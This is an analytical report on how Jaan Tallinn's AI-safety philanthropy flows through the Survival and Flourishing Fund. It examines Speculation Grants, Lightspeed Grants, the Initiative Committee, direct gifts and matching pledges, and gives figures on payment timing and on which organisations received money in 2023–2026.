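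The 2025 list therefore mixes small grants with large ones. Of the 82 Speculation Grants, 34 were for $30,000 or less and together made up under a tenth of the total. SecureBio, for example, received $20,000 of its $754,000 early. The 15 grants of $200,000 or more made up 56% of the total.

Whether a Speculation Grant is a token amount also depends on the size of the applicant. Amplifying AI Safety's $30,000 Speculation Grant equaled its full recommendation. Before the round decided, Speculators had awarded at least half of the final recommendation to 20 of the 88 entries and less than a tenth to 18 others.

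By the time SFF announced the 2025 results, it had paid out $6.74 million of the $7.67 million in awards. Most of the remainder, $0.88 million, had become part of matching pledges, which recipients could collect only by raising money elsewhere. The $6.74 million was 19% of what SFF expected to distribute, or 27% excluding all matching pledges.

For Tallinn, the gain on the whole round is modest. By the earlier estimate, a grant delayed by five months loses about 11% of its value. If Speculation Grants reach their recipients five months before the rest, they avoid that loss on 19% of the money, which is worth about 2% of the round. A donor convinced that time was very short would want Speculators to advance much more. The Speculators apparently had the budget to do so but chose smaller sums.

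Early payment can matter more to a single recipient than the average suggests. An organisation that would otherwise have to dismiss its staff in July gains far more from $200,000 in June than from the same amount in December. SFF's lists do not give the date or reason for each Speculation Grant, so readers cannot tell from them how many recipients were in that position.

Because Speculators pay before the round decides, they sometimes award more than it recommends. This excess fell from almost half of the money they advanced in the second round of 2023 to 8% by 2025. Speculators may have become better at predicting the Recommenders. The fall may also come from the token grants of $10,000, which can't exceed a recommendation by more than that amount. Large grants can still differ greatly from the panel's recommendation. In 2024, Speculators awarded $480,000 to the Machine Intelligence and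 Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, for which the round recommended $32,000.

### Who gets past the Speculators

Because of the ticket, Speculators are now the first to judge nearly every application, which was not their original job. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses them, and none specialises in a particular track or theme. Fewer than half let SFF publish their names, and most of the 18 named in February 2025 work on AI.

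Recommenders can add an application that no Speculator supported. They seldom do, according to SFF, but it mattered a good deal in a few cases. SFF's 2025 list has six entries without a Speculation Grant. One is the Civic AI Security Program, which teaches people what AI systems can do and was recommended for $600,000.

In 2024 nine entries had no Speculation Grant, and eight of them received all or most of their support from the Fairness Track. These eight, which included research groups at Brown University and the University of California, Berkeley, received more than four-fifths of the money that the track's Recommenders directed that year. The Recommenders most likely brought them in, although SFF may have left some small grants off the list. If so, the Recommenders whom SFF had recruited to widen its view mostly wanted to fund organisations that its Speculators had not chosen.

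By 2025, most of the Fairness Track's choices, including Angelina Wang's laboratory at Cornell University and the AI & Democracy Foundation, had a Speculation Grant. Four of the 18 named Speculators served as Recommenders on the Freedom or Fairness Track in 2024 or 2025.

Habryka, who designed the Speculation Grants process and software with Critch, left the requirement out of Lightcone Commons, where quarterly rounds make an advance less necessary. SFF has kept the requirement and extended it to the three theme rounds. Climate and animal charities must therefore persuade the same pool of Speculators before any specialist reads their applications. Speculators can move an application into a theme round where they think it has a better chance, even if the applicant did not request it.

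## Paying outside the rounds: Lightspeed Grants, the Initiative Committee and direct gifts

In April 2022 Tallinn wrote that if the price of Ether held, he would owe more than SFF could distribute, because the S-Process alone "can't handle such amount". A Recommender has about 30 hours whether the round has $5 million or $50 million, so unless SFF recruits more people, a bigger budget means bigger grants after the same amount of thought. A round can also fund only the organisations that enter it, and a university institute that needs millions may never have heard of SFF.

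The remark was truer of 2022 than it is now. The 2026 Main Round distributed $63.64 million by much the same method, though with twelve Recommenders instead of six and with money from Moskovitz. In the meantime, Tallinn sent tens of millions of dollars by other routes.

### Lightspeed Grants

*Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023) offered applicants a form that should take one or two hours and an answer within 60 days. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, ran the programme, and Tallinn was the main funder. Habryka had made grants for more than five years, and he thought applicants spent too long on forms and then waited months without hearing back. Donors added to the delay by playing what he called "donor-chicken", each waiting to see whether another would pay first.

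Lightspeed Grants had a budget of $5 million and accepted requests from $5,000 to $5 million. Individuals could apply without finding a fiscal sponsor, since Hack Club Bank would act as one if needed. Anyone who needed money sooner could ask for a "venture grant" and get an answer in 14 days. This part was not new, as SFF's Speculators made the venture grants out of their existing budgets.

In the comments on *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka described the programme as a kind of spin-off from SFF, intended partly to create competition between different ways of distributing Tallinn's money. The five or so evaluators were not Recommenders in SFF's rounds before or after, so an applicant one panel disliked could try the other.

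Evaluators drew marginal value functions, as in the S-Process, but shared the cost of a grant differently. The program first calculated what each evaluator would fund alone. If four evaluators each wanted to give the same organisation $1,000, it received $1,000 and each evaluator got $750 back to spend on their next choice. The program repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund.

In the invented round from earlier, Ann directs $200,000 and Ben $100,000. Ben would give the laboratory about $19,000 on his own. Ann also likes the laboratory, so they split that cost and spend their refunds. Some of Ben's refund goes to the laboratory too, which produces another refund. The grants settle at about $128,000 for the laboratory, $88,000 for the policy group and $84,000 for the summer school, which would have had $100,000 under the S-Process. This is fairer to Ann because Ben now pays his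 share of a grant he wanted. But he still has a reason to misstate his preferences, since pretending not to care about the laboratory would get the summer school its $100,000 back.

### Was it fast?

Applications closed on 6 July 2023. On 29 July Lightcone emailed more than 200 applicants who had asked for both a venture grant and a place in the full round. It told them that the time for venture grants was over, that they would probably hear on 14 August and that money would go out by the end of August. On this schedule, someone who applied on the last day would have waited 39 days for a decision and about eight weeks for the money. Someone who applied on the first day would have waited 68 days for a decision, about a week longer than promised. SFF's rounds take several times as long.

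Whether Lightcone kept its 14-day promise is harder to check. Habryka later recalled, in a discussion titled *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again*, that Lightcone had told everyone within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant. But the email of 29 July, sent 23 days after the deadline, would have been partly unnecessary if all those people already had a firm answer. Another participant remembered decisions coming much later than expected, but still fairly quickly, and thought Lightcone had kept applicants well informed. One applicant, who wanted to monitor wastewater in places such as Nigeria, heard nothing for months because Lightcone's email to him had bounced.

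The Survival and Flourishing Fund included $9.62 million from Lightspeed in the total for its second round of 2023 and attributed all of it to Tallinn. That was nearly twice Lightspeed's original budget. The individual grants add up to $5.67 million in a first instalment and $3.95 million in a second. Of the 95 recipients, 27 appear only in the second instalment. This fits Habryka's recollection that more money arrived after the decisions and that Lightcone then funded some applicants it had rejected.

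The median Lightspeed grant was about $55,000, compared with $380,000 in SFF's first round of 2023. Many recipients were individual researchers, and some grants were as small as $1,000. So besides being fast, the programme let Tallinn fund people for whom applying to SFF would have been a lot of trouble.

For 68 of these 95 grants, SFF's announcement gives a name and an amount but lists the purpose and receiving charity as "TBD" and refers readers to an announcement from Lightspeed. Those 68 grants total $4.7 million.

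SFF's full grants list also includes about $2 million of the second instalment, so adding the whole $9.62 million to that list double-counts that money. Without the overlap, the known payments outside the list in 2023 come to about $14 million instead of $16.2 million, close to the $14.3 million gap between Tallinn's total and the list. The match may be partly luck, since the mismatches among his largest donations remain.

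### Why there was no second round

Lightspeed Grants never ran again. Lightcone had paid five evaluators $20,000 each and used about eight months of staff time, much of it Habryka's. Habryka thought the program would need about $500,000 a year to continue, or about 5% of the roughly $10 million it had distributed.

He had trouble finding that money. He said Open Philanthropy, the foundation that handled most of Moskovitz's giving, would pay only for Lightcone's work on LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) partly supports his account. The foundation recommended $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work, but the rest could also pay for exploring new projects. Lightcone was also dealing with a lawsuit from FTX.

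Tallinn could have paid for a second Lightspeed round himself. In 2024 he gave Lightcone about $2.2 million in general support, more than four times what Habryka wanted for running Lightspeed. A donor who thought that every month counted would have had good reason to keep the programme going. But money might not have been enough, since Habryka also complained that the round had distracted the whole organisation.

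### The Initiative Committee

In 2024 SFF began making grants without waiting for anyone to apply. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, Tallinn discusses possible grants with two SFF advisers, Critch and the software engineer Eric Rogstad, and with two to five anonymous people who vote on each one. Tallinn and Critch wrote the committee's priorities after hearing from others. The members think of a project or choose an organisation, then approach the people who could do the work.

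SFF advises people with proposals to apply to the S-Process instead of writing to the Initiative Committee. It offers an email address for the committee but calls the address "by-default unresponsive" and does not promise to read every message.

The committee made 28 grants in 2024, worth $16.6 million, not far below the $19.86 million from that year's main round. (Two identical entries of $100,000 for the same person's work on chip prototypes may be one grant listed twice.) The largest was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. Others went to the foundation behind the messaging app Signal ($1 million), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's work at Stanford ($400,000) and the statistics website Our World in Data ($300,000). Some of these recipients probably wouldn't have filled in SFF's form and then looked for a Speculator.

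SFF pays the committee's grants through its sister company, SFC, which can fund businesses. At least $2.3 million went to companies and individuals, including $1.2 million for an AI safety project at the media company HitRecord. Mowshowitz received $200,000 as an "unconditional gift", which is relevant when weighing his favourable verdict on the S-Process, although he is also one of its more detailed critics.

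The committee gave about $6.1 million to organisations that the main round also funded that year. The round recommended $513,500 for Lightcone, and the committee gave it another $1.72 million in general support, plus $200,000 for chip prototypes. The AI Policy Institute got $142,000 from the round and $300,000 from the committee. In these cases the committee gave more money to organisations that the S-Process Recommenders had already considered or were about to consider.

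This method should be quick, because there is no deadline, no set of 200 applications to review and no need to get twelve people into the same meetings. Legal checks and payment still take time. How much time the method saves is unknown, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives only the year of each grant.

The tradeoff is that outsiders can see much less of how Tallinn decides. SFF publishes the recipients and amounts, but not the voters' names, their reasons, whether any of them objected, or how many votes a grant needs. The S-Process at least uses an asterisk to mark a grant that a Recommender disowned. Anonymity protects voters from lobbying and may make it easier for them to turn down an idea that Tallinn likes, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a voter has ties to a recipient.

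The list has no committee grants for 2025 or 2026. The committee may not have stopped, since SFF warns that recent grants may be missing and in 2026 still described how it pays committee grants. If it did stop, Tallinn gave up what was probably his quickest way of making large grants through SFF while AI was advancing fast, which would count against the view that short timelines determine how he gives.

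### Gifts that Tallinn makes himself

Direct gifts are the simplest channel, with one decision-maker. Four large gifts in 2023 seem to have gone through neither SFF nor Lightspeed, and together they made up 13% of the total Tallinn reported for that year. The largest, $2.8 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the $1 million for the Carnegie Mellon laboratory both funded research on how AI systems and people can cooperate and avoid conflict. No panel seems to have publicly compared these gifts with other uses of the money.

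The gift to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT is a rare case in which Tallinn's judgment can be compared with the Recommenders'. Tallinn gave the group $1 million before SFF's second round of 2023 had finished, and the Recommenders then recommended $223,000, less than a quarter as much. SFF treated the gift as replacing the recommendation, so the group received $1 million in all. Tallinn may have been right to give more, and he knew Tegmark well, since they had founded the Future of Life Institute together.

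People outside Tallinn's circle can hardly use this route. When Austin Chen applied to Lightspeed in 2023 for money that his organisation, Manifund, could pass on to unusual individuals, he wondered whether the request was out of scope and whether he should "reach out to Jaan directly" instead. He could reasonably consider that, but a stranger with an equally good idea would have had to use the application form.

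Tallinn has also given money, as a philanthropic partner, to the AI Safety Fund, which he doesn't control. The fund began in late 2023 with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its backers. It has over $10 million, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that those four companies founded. The forum does not say how much of that came from Tallinn. A charity called the Meridian Institute ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing, and the forum then took over.

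This was probably his slowest channel. The fund asked for proposals in biosecurity, cybersecurity and other areas, received more than 100, and chose 11 that together got over $5 million. It announced them more than a year and a half after it began, when the forum had already taken over, and still had money left. By Tallinn's own definition, his contribution became an endpoint grant only when the fund passed it on. The 11 include Apollo Research, FAR AI and SecureBio, which his money already goes to, and Faculty, a company in which his investment firm held a stake of nearly 9% in 2020.

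The amounts below cover different years, and the total for the 2025 round already includes most of that year's Speculation Grants.

| Channel | Who decides | Application needed | Time to payment | Money moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Process round | Recommenders, then Tallinn | Yes | Five to eight months or more from the deadline | $34.3 million recommended in 2025, including matching pledges |
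| Speculation Grant | One Speculator | Yes | Often about two months | $7.7 million awarded in 2025 |
| Lightspeed Grants | About five evaluators, weighted by the funders | Yes, a short one | About eight weeks from the deadline as planned, longer for the second instalment | $9.6 million in 2023 |
| Initiative Committee | Two to five anonymous voters, in discussion with Tallinn and two advisers | No | Not published | $16.6 million in 2024 |
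| Direct gift | Tallinn | No | Not published | At least $5.8 million in 2023 |
| AI Safety Fund | The fund's managers, after a review | Yes | More than a year and a half from the fund's start for some of the money | Over $10 million raised; Tallinn's share not published |

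## Bringing in other donors: matching pledges

The AI Safety Fund combines Tallinn's money with that of several companies. Since 2025 he has also tried to find other donors for organisations that apply to SFF by making some of his grants depend on what they raise elsewhere. In the comments on his overview of 2024, Tallinn called this an experiment to help applicants "fundraise more widely", because SFF's funds were getting "ridiculously contested". He said applicants were free to ignore it.

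SFF's stated aims are similar. It wants the causes it supports to have a wider range of donors and organisations to depend less on SFF. It also hopes to encourage people who would like to give more, and to rely partly on other donors' judgement of how much an organisation should receive. Matching delays payment until another donor has given, and SFF directs applicants who need money urgently to Speculation Grants.

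### The terms

Applicants opt in to matching on the ordinary application form, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. They choose a matching rate, the amount they want first as an ordinary grant, a fundraising target for outside donations, a deadline, and any donors whose gifts should not count. The largest possible pledge is the fundraising target multiplied by the rate.

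The matching rate is the number of dollars the Funder adds for each outside dollar. A "2-to-1" match, or 2x, means $2 from Tallinn for every $1 raised, and 0.25x means 25 cents. Applicants can choose any rate from 0.25x to 4x. Tallinn's share also seems to come first in the "1:2" match for the AI laboratory inspection prize, to which he will add $5 million on top of his first $5 million. If others give $2 for each of those matching dollars, or $10 million in total, the prize reaches $20 million, the maximum SFF advertises.

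SFF's example is again the fictional Beta Institute, which asks for $35,000 outright and a 2x match on $50,000 of donations, so the pledge can be at most $100,000. If the round recommends $20,000, all of it is an ordinary grant. If the round recommends $100,000, the first $35,000 is an ordinary grant and the other $65,000 is a pledge. If it recommends $250,000, the pledge reaches its $100,000 limit and the other $150,000 is an ordinary grant.

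Outside donations must be money and must arrive between SFF's announcement of the pledge and the deadline. They can come from individuals, foundations or companies, but not from the Funder or an entity the Funder finances. When Tallinn was the only Funder, a recipient could use a grant from Open Philanthropy to draw its match. For the 2026 pledges it probably can't, because Moskovitz is now a Funder too, and he and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Open Philanthropy's main funders, according to its *Dustin Moskovitz*. Many recipients already have Tallinn and Moskovitz as donors, so they will probably need to find others to draw the match in 2026.

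After each quarter, an organisation can send SFF copies of its donor acknowledgements. SFF checks them, and then Tallinn pays. Each quarterly payment must be at least $10,000, so an organisation that draws $10,000 of a $16,000 pledge in the spring cannot claim the remaining $6,000 later. Tallinn keeps whatever an organisation has not drawn by its deadline. He could also decline to pay, because the pledges are not legally binding, though SFF describes them as a strong intention.

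### What an applicant gains by asking

SFF rewards applicants for taking this risk. The program first calculates what each organisation would receive without matching and how much the Recommenders value that grant. It then calculates how much they would value the same grant plus the outside money the match should bring in. Dividing the second value by the first gives a "leverage multiplier". The program raises the Recommenders' curves for that organisation by this multiplier, then runs the simulation again.

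In the invented round, Ann gave the policy group $80,000. She valued the first dollar at 8 and the last at 4, an average of 6, so the total value was 480,000. If the group asks for the whole amount as a 1x match, it would need to raise another $80,000 from outside. Those dollars would be worth 2 each on average, or 160,000 in total, so the multiplier would be 640,000 ÷ 480,000 = 1.33. With a 4x match, the group would need only $20,000 from outside, and the multiplier would be about 1.15. SFF also adjusts for the share of the pledge it expects the organisation to draw, which would lower both multipliers.

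With a multiplier of 1.33, the policy group's recommendation rises from $80,000 to about $91,000, and the laboratory loses the difference. But all of the $91,000 depends on fundraising. The group does better than with the plain grant only if it raises more than $80,000, or if the match attracts donors it would not have had otherwise. If it would have raised $50,000 anyway and the match brings in nobody new, Tallinn also pays $50,000, and the group gets $30,000 less than it would have with the plain grant.

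### The 2025 pledges

Most of the 2025 recommendation for Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, was a matching pledge. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the round recommended $1,133,000. Speculators had already awarded $205,000 of this, and the other $928,000 was a 1x matching pledge with a deadline of 31 March 2026. SFF deducts a Speculation Grant first from the ordinary grant and then from the pledge, so the pledge may originally have been larger.

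To draw the whole pledge, Palisade had to raise $928,000 from others, which would have given it about $2.06 million in total. Raising $300,000 would have given it $805,000, less than the round had recommended, and raising nothing would have left it with only the $205,000. At a matching rate of 0.25x, it would have needed to raise $3.7 million to draw the same pledge, and at 4x only $232,000.

SFF lists 29 pledges for that round, worth $8.83 million, or 26% of the money recommended. (Another $0.88 million in pledges overlaps with Speculation Grants.) Dividing each pledge by its rate shows how much outsiders had to give:

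| Deadline | Pledges | Pledged by Tallinn | Outside money needed to draw it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 4 | $1.88 million | $1.78 million |
| 31 March 2026 | 7 | $2.00 million | $4.58 million |
| 30 June 2026 | 7 | $2.40 million | $2.22 million |
| 30 September 2026 | 11 | $2.55 million | $6.86 million |
| Total | 29 | $8.83 million | $15.44 million |

Most recipients chose 1x. The Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR AI, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Effective Institutions Project chose 0.25x, and together those four needed $9.1 million of the $15.4 million. FAR AI had to raise almost $2.9 million to receive its full $719,000.

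For twelve of the 29 organisations, including Palisade, the whole recommendation consisted of the pledge and the Speculation Grant, so they had very little money from the round in the meantime. The round had recommended about $7.2 million for these twelve, of which Speculators had awarded at most $1.05 million. Principles of Intelligence, which SFF also lists under its older name, PIBBSS, had $20,000 of its recommended $1,014,000.

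All the deadlines have passed, but SFF does not seem to have published how much the recipients drew. In November 2026, more than four months after the deadline, its grants list still showed the full $500,000 pledge to the AI Futures Project without indicating whether the group had raised the money. Until SFF publishes the payments, the programme's effect on fundraising is unknown, and so is up to a quarter of what Tallinn gave through the 2025 round.

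In the 2026 Main Round, 39 grants included matching pledges, totaling $9.0 million. Tallinn made all of these pledges, and Moskovitz's part of the round has no matching condition. Fourteen of the 29 recipients from 2025 have a pledge again. They may have been pleased with the first pledge, but many had to apply in April 2026, before its deadline had passed. Palisade received $1,842,000 from the two Funders in 2026, none of it as a matching pledge.

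### When the delay is worth it

If a match takes nine months longer to arrive than an ordinary grant, a donor who sees a 25% chance each year that money will come too late would value each matched dollar at about 81 cents. At a rate of 1x, each matched dollar comes with one outside dollar. If outside money is equally useful and equally late, the match beats the ordinary grant when at least 24 cents of each outside dollar would not otherwise have gone to AI safety. If the yearly chance is 50%, the threshold is 68 cents.

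Matching can therefore make sense even for a donor in a hurry, if it brings in a lot of new money. Whether Tallinn's match did so is hard to judge without knowing who the other donors were. A foundation that moves a grant from one AI safety group to another to draw the match adds no new money to the field.

### Would the money have come anyway?

Funders who offer to match donations often say they will double a gift when they would have given the money anyway. SFF's offer is more honest, because an organisation that raises nothing by its deadline gets nothing from the pledge. A donor who gives Palisade $1,000 while the pledge is open therefore causes another $1,000 to reach Palisade.

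There are two exceptions. Once an organisation has raised enough to draw the full pledge, or is certain to, a further gift draws no more money from Tallinn. He can also make up the shortfall himself, since Funders remain free to make grants that the S-Process did not recommend. If donors expect him to do this for an organisation he favours, the matching condition gives them much less reason to donate.

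The objection is stronger for the field as a whole. SFF presents pledges as another way to structure money it would otherwise have recommended as ordinary grants, so Palisade would probably have received most of the $928,000 without conditions if it had not asked for a match. When a pledge fails, Tallinn keeps the money and may well give it to another AI safety group the next year. In that case, an outside donor to Palisade may think the gift has doubled the money available for AI safety, when its effect is partly to choose which group gets Tallinn's dollar.

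The outside gifts may not be new either. SFF counts donations promised before the pledge existed, and donations from people who have never heard of it, towards the match. These rules mean that organisations don't have to prove why each donor gave, which would be nearly impossible. But they also mean that even if an organisation drew its full pledge, this would not show that matching had persuaded anyone to give more.

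### Does matching favour good fundraisers?

Matching pledges favour organisations with many supporters, because they can draw more of their pledges and because SFF's program gives more weight to applicants it expects to draw more. Researchers working on something few donors understand are at a disadvantage on both counts. The five largest pledges of 2025 made up 54% of the money and went to organisations already well known in AI safety. The largest was $1,392,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

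SFF's answer is that matching is optional and applicants choose their own terms. The Flourishing Future Foundation picked 3x, so it needed only $90,000 from others to draw $270,000. A single foundation grant could cover that without a public campaign. Applicants with few supporters can also ask for most of their money as an ordinary grant and request matching only for the rest.

But a matching rate that is easy to meet earns a smaller multiplier, and an applicant that ignores matching competes against others whose curves the program has raised. When funds are as contested as Tallinn says, some of the money for the higher recommendations has to come from applicants that didn't ask for matching.

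Tallinn and SFF might reply that success with other donors is useful evidence, since the programme aims partly to defer to those donors. Donors who know an organisation well may notice strengths or problems that a Recommender with 30 hours for more than 200 applications would miss, but they may also just respond to a well-written appeal. The bias seems tolerable while pledges are only a quarter of the round, though it would matter more if SFF used them for most of its money.

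### A list for other donors

SFF also has a way of interesting other donors that doesn't delay anyone's money. After the 2025 round, it published the results of simulating an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million in funding, so that other people could fund what Tallinn had not. It included only amounts that were at least $100,000 or at least a tenth of what the organisation had asked for. The 55 entries total $4.85 million in the smaller scenario and $14.2 million in the larger one.

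The list is also the best evidence that the round was as contested as Tallinn said. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and Manifold for Charity are not among the round's recommendations, but with another $5 million they would have received $360,000 and $580,000, respectively. Palisade would have received $40,000 more in the smaller scenario and $460,000 more in the larger one.

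A donor could use the two schemes together. The evaluation group METR was due another $220,000 in the smaller scenario and had a pledge of $428,000 at 1x, open until 30 September 2026. A donor who gave METR the $220,000 before then, while enough of the pledge was left to match it, could have brought METR $440,000 in total.

The list takes little effort to produce and draws on months of work by the Recommenders. It is less useful to donors whose opinions differ from Tallinn's, because the amounts depend on how much he trusts each Recommender, and SFF does not explain them. SFF also asked readers who made significant contributions to get in touch, but it does not seem to have announced any results.

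### Donors who join the process

The largest known contribution from another donor so far is the $29 million from Moskovitz, a new Funder, in the 2026 Main Round. That is nearly twice what outsiders would have had to give to draw every 2025 matching pledge in full. Some of it may replace grants that his foundation would have made to the same organisations, and SFF has not published an explanation of why he joined.

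Zvi Mowshowitz expects a lot of new money from people who can sell shares once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. He worries that, left alone, these donors will choose safe and familiar organisations, fail to coordinate with one another, or hold on to the money for years. He recommends Lightcone Commons, Habryka's platform, partly because anyone giving away at least $100,000 in 2026 can take part as a funder. Funders choose which evaluators to follow, and those who like the same project share its cost.

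Tallinn's offer of $10 million for the platform's first round is a kind of match, since it depends on other donors giving $10 million. But the condition applies to the round as a whole, so no organisation has to find its own donors before it can receive his money.

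## Checking the result: who was funded, and how soon

Tallinn was the only Funder of the 2025 round, so its results are a good guide to where his money goes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 88 recommendations worth $34.33 million, with a median of $240,500. The ten largest accounted for 38% of the money and the smaller half of the list for 15%. Habryka, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that many of the most effective grants are small. If he is right, a round can do well on small grants while spending only a small share of its money on them.

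### How much went to AI

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the AI share at 86% and the biosecurity share at 7%. It assigns each organisation to one or two causes based on the organisation's website. The low figure for each cause counts only organisations that clearly work mainly on it, the high figure adds the full grant of every organisation that does some work on it, and the best guess is halfway between. For AI the range is $28.2 million to $30.6 million, or 82% to 89% of the post's total. That total is $103,000 below SFF's, exactly the size of the grant to Forethought Research, so the author may have missed that entry. Including it would hardly change the shares.

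A stricter count of the same list gives a wider range. It treats an organisation as working on AI only if that is plainly its main business, and puts broader or unclear cases in a group of their own:

| Group | Entries | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly AI | 58 | $23.98 million | 70% |
| Broader or unclear | 24 | $7.13 million | 21% |
| Biological threats | 3 | $2.31 million | 7% |
| Fertility and longevity | 2 | $0.89 million | 3% |
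| Food supply after disasters | 1 | $0.03 million | under 1% |

AI therefore received between 70% and 91%. The broader group includes Lightcone Infrastructure, the forecasting site Metaculus, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on both AI and biological risks, and a few small organisations whose work isn't clear from their names. SFF describes almost every grant as "general support", so the stated purposes don't show which grants were for AI. Most of the broader group probably does some work on AI, so the post's 86% is a reasonable estimate.

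Within the 58, about $13 million, more than half of the money, went to groups that work on policy, law, forecasting, journalism or public information. The share would be larger if it included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, which do both public and technical work. This focus matches what Tallinn told Hsu about turning to legislators and then to the public.

The post's author also had the impression that SFF used to spread its money more widely, and the grants list supports this. By the strict count, organisations working mainly on AI received about $7.0 million of the $18.2 million that SFF recommended in 2022, or 39%. From 2022 to 2025, the yearly total grew by $16.1 million and funding for these organisations grew by $16.9 million, so funding for everything else fell slightly.

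All the growth therefore went to AI, which is consistent with both a donor becoming more worried about AI and many more AI organisations asking for money. According to the post, several earlier recipients have also switched to AI in the last year or two. The strict count misses these switches when the organisation stays in the broader group, so the true shift may be larger.

### The largest recipients

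The AI Futures Project received the largest single recommendation of 2025, $2,035,000. The AI Policy Institute followed with $1,635,000 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with $1,607,000. The grants for SecureBio and SecureDNA go to the same charity and would rank first if combined.

A longer view gives a different order. These are the organisations with the most money under Tallinn's name on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list from 2020 to the 2026 Main Round, including matching pledges that they may not have drawn:

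| Organisation | First year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure, including LessWrong | 2020 | $9.1 million |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | 2023 | $8.0 million |
| METR, earlier the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | $6.2 million |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, earlier Alpenglow | 2021 | $5.6 million |
| FAR AI | 2022 | $5.5 million |
| SecureBio and SecureDNA | 2023 | $4.1 million |
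| Mila | 2024 | $4.0 million |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | $3.8 million |

These eight account for about a quarter of the money listed under his name.

The top two are close to Tallinn. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, helped develop the S-Process. Estonian World describes Tallinn as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, and $2.3 million of the money for the center and its Action Fund came through the Initiative Committee, whose discussions he joins. A donor who sits on a board knows the organisation unusually well and can act quickly, but he is badly placed to notice when people he doesn't know would do the work better.

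### Three cases

SFF's list gives the round for each grant but not the date of the application, award or payment, so each grant can only be dated to a period of months.

The AI Futures Project first appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, with $505,000. That round ran in the second half of the year, and the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Money from the round could have arrived at most nine months before publication, and probably much closer to it, though a Speculation Grant could have come sooner.

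The group publicly thanked Tallinn, which makes this the clearest case of his money reaching a new organisation while it still needed help to start, though nobody can say how long it would have taken to start without him. A year later SFF recommended four times as much. Speculators had awarded $95,000 of it early, $500,000 depended on matching donations, and the remaining $1.44 million was to follow the announcement.

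One large grant went to METR, a team that already existed as ARC Evals, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center. SFF recommended $3,247,000 for it in the first round, and Tallinn had paid at least 57% of that by December, going by his largest donations of 2023.

The center had also received a recommendation of $2,179,000 in the second round of 2022, so Tallinn's money did not create the team. By the 2024 round the team had its own legal entity and its present name. It has since become known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and forecasters use these measurements to estimate timelines. The 2023 grant helped pay for the team's work while it became independent, although other donors may have contributed as much.

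The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had the slowest route to its money of the three. According to SFF's announcement, Speculators awarded it $215,000 of its $1,607,000 for 2025, but SFF's grants list now marks the whole sum as a matching pledge. The institute had until 31 December 2025 to raise the outside money. Because SFF pays matches after the end of a quarter, Tallinn's match for anything raised in the last three months of 2025 could not arrive until 2026.

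SFF treated Palisade's advance in much the same way. Only $10,000 of Palisade's $1,133,000 now appears without a condition, so Palisade could count on much less than the $205,000 that Speculators had awarded.

Overall, the round was closer to the slow cases than to the fast one. When SFF announced the 2025 results, $18.42 million was still unpaid, more than half of the expected total. More than half of the rest depended on matching.

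### What recipients can count on

Recipients have said little in public about waiting for SFF's money. Their comments on Tallinn's overview of 2024 were mostly thanks. One reader thought Tallinn had funded a huge part, "perhaps a majority", of the good attempts to prevent a catastrophe. Organisations that hope for another grant have a reason to keep complaints private, so their silence does not prove that the delays are harmless. The frankest criticism has come from evaluators.

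SFF's list does show how much an organisation's support can change from year to year. These are the amounts under Tallinn's name for five organisations, in thousands of dollars, again including matching pledges:

| Organisation | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | 1,154 | 427 | 1,159 | 113 | 30 | 111 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 1,218 | 0 | 1,327 | 0 | 200 | 207 |
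| FAR AI | 0 | 524 | 3,555 | 383 | 919 | 104 |
| METR | 0 | 0 | 3,247 | 204 | 548 | 2,201 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 1,607 | 0 |

A low figure may mean that the organisation asked for less, found money elsewhere or did not apply, or that a different group of Recommenders judged it differently. A director could not have predicted next year's grant from this year's, yet staff contracts and leases last longer than one round.

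SFF recommended more than $1 million in 2023 for ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear war, and less than a tenth of that the next year. By 2025 ALLFED had reportedly had to downsize drastically. It had income besides Tallinn's money, so the drop in SFF funding may not have been the main cause, but a loss that large would hurt any small research group.

Unpredictable grants also slow down spending, because an organisation that doubts it will get another grant has good reason to save part of the current one. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz described the opposite pressure, with groups feeling they must spend the money they have in order to justify asking for more. He and the other Recommenders told a few recipients that they need not hurry. So money that reaches an organisation within months may not produce any work for a year or more, and Tallinn's count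 of endpoint grants would not show the delay.

Adding Moskovitz as a second Funder seems to be the most effective way SFF has tried so far to reduce the dependence on one donor. In the 2026 Main Round he gave FAR AI $771,000 and ALLFED $562,000, the latter without a matching condition and five times the amount under Tallinn's name. Both donors could still change their minds in the same year, but that is less likely than a single donor doing so.

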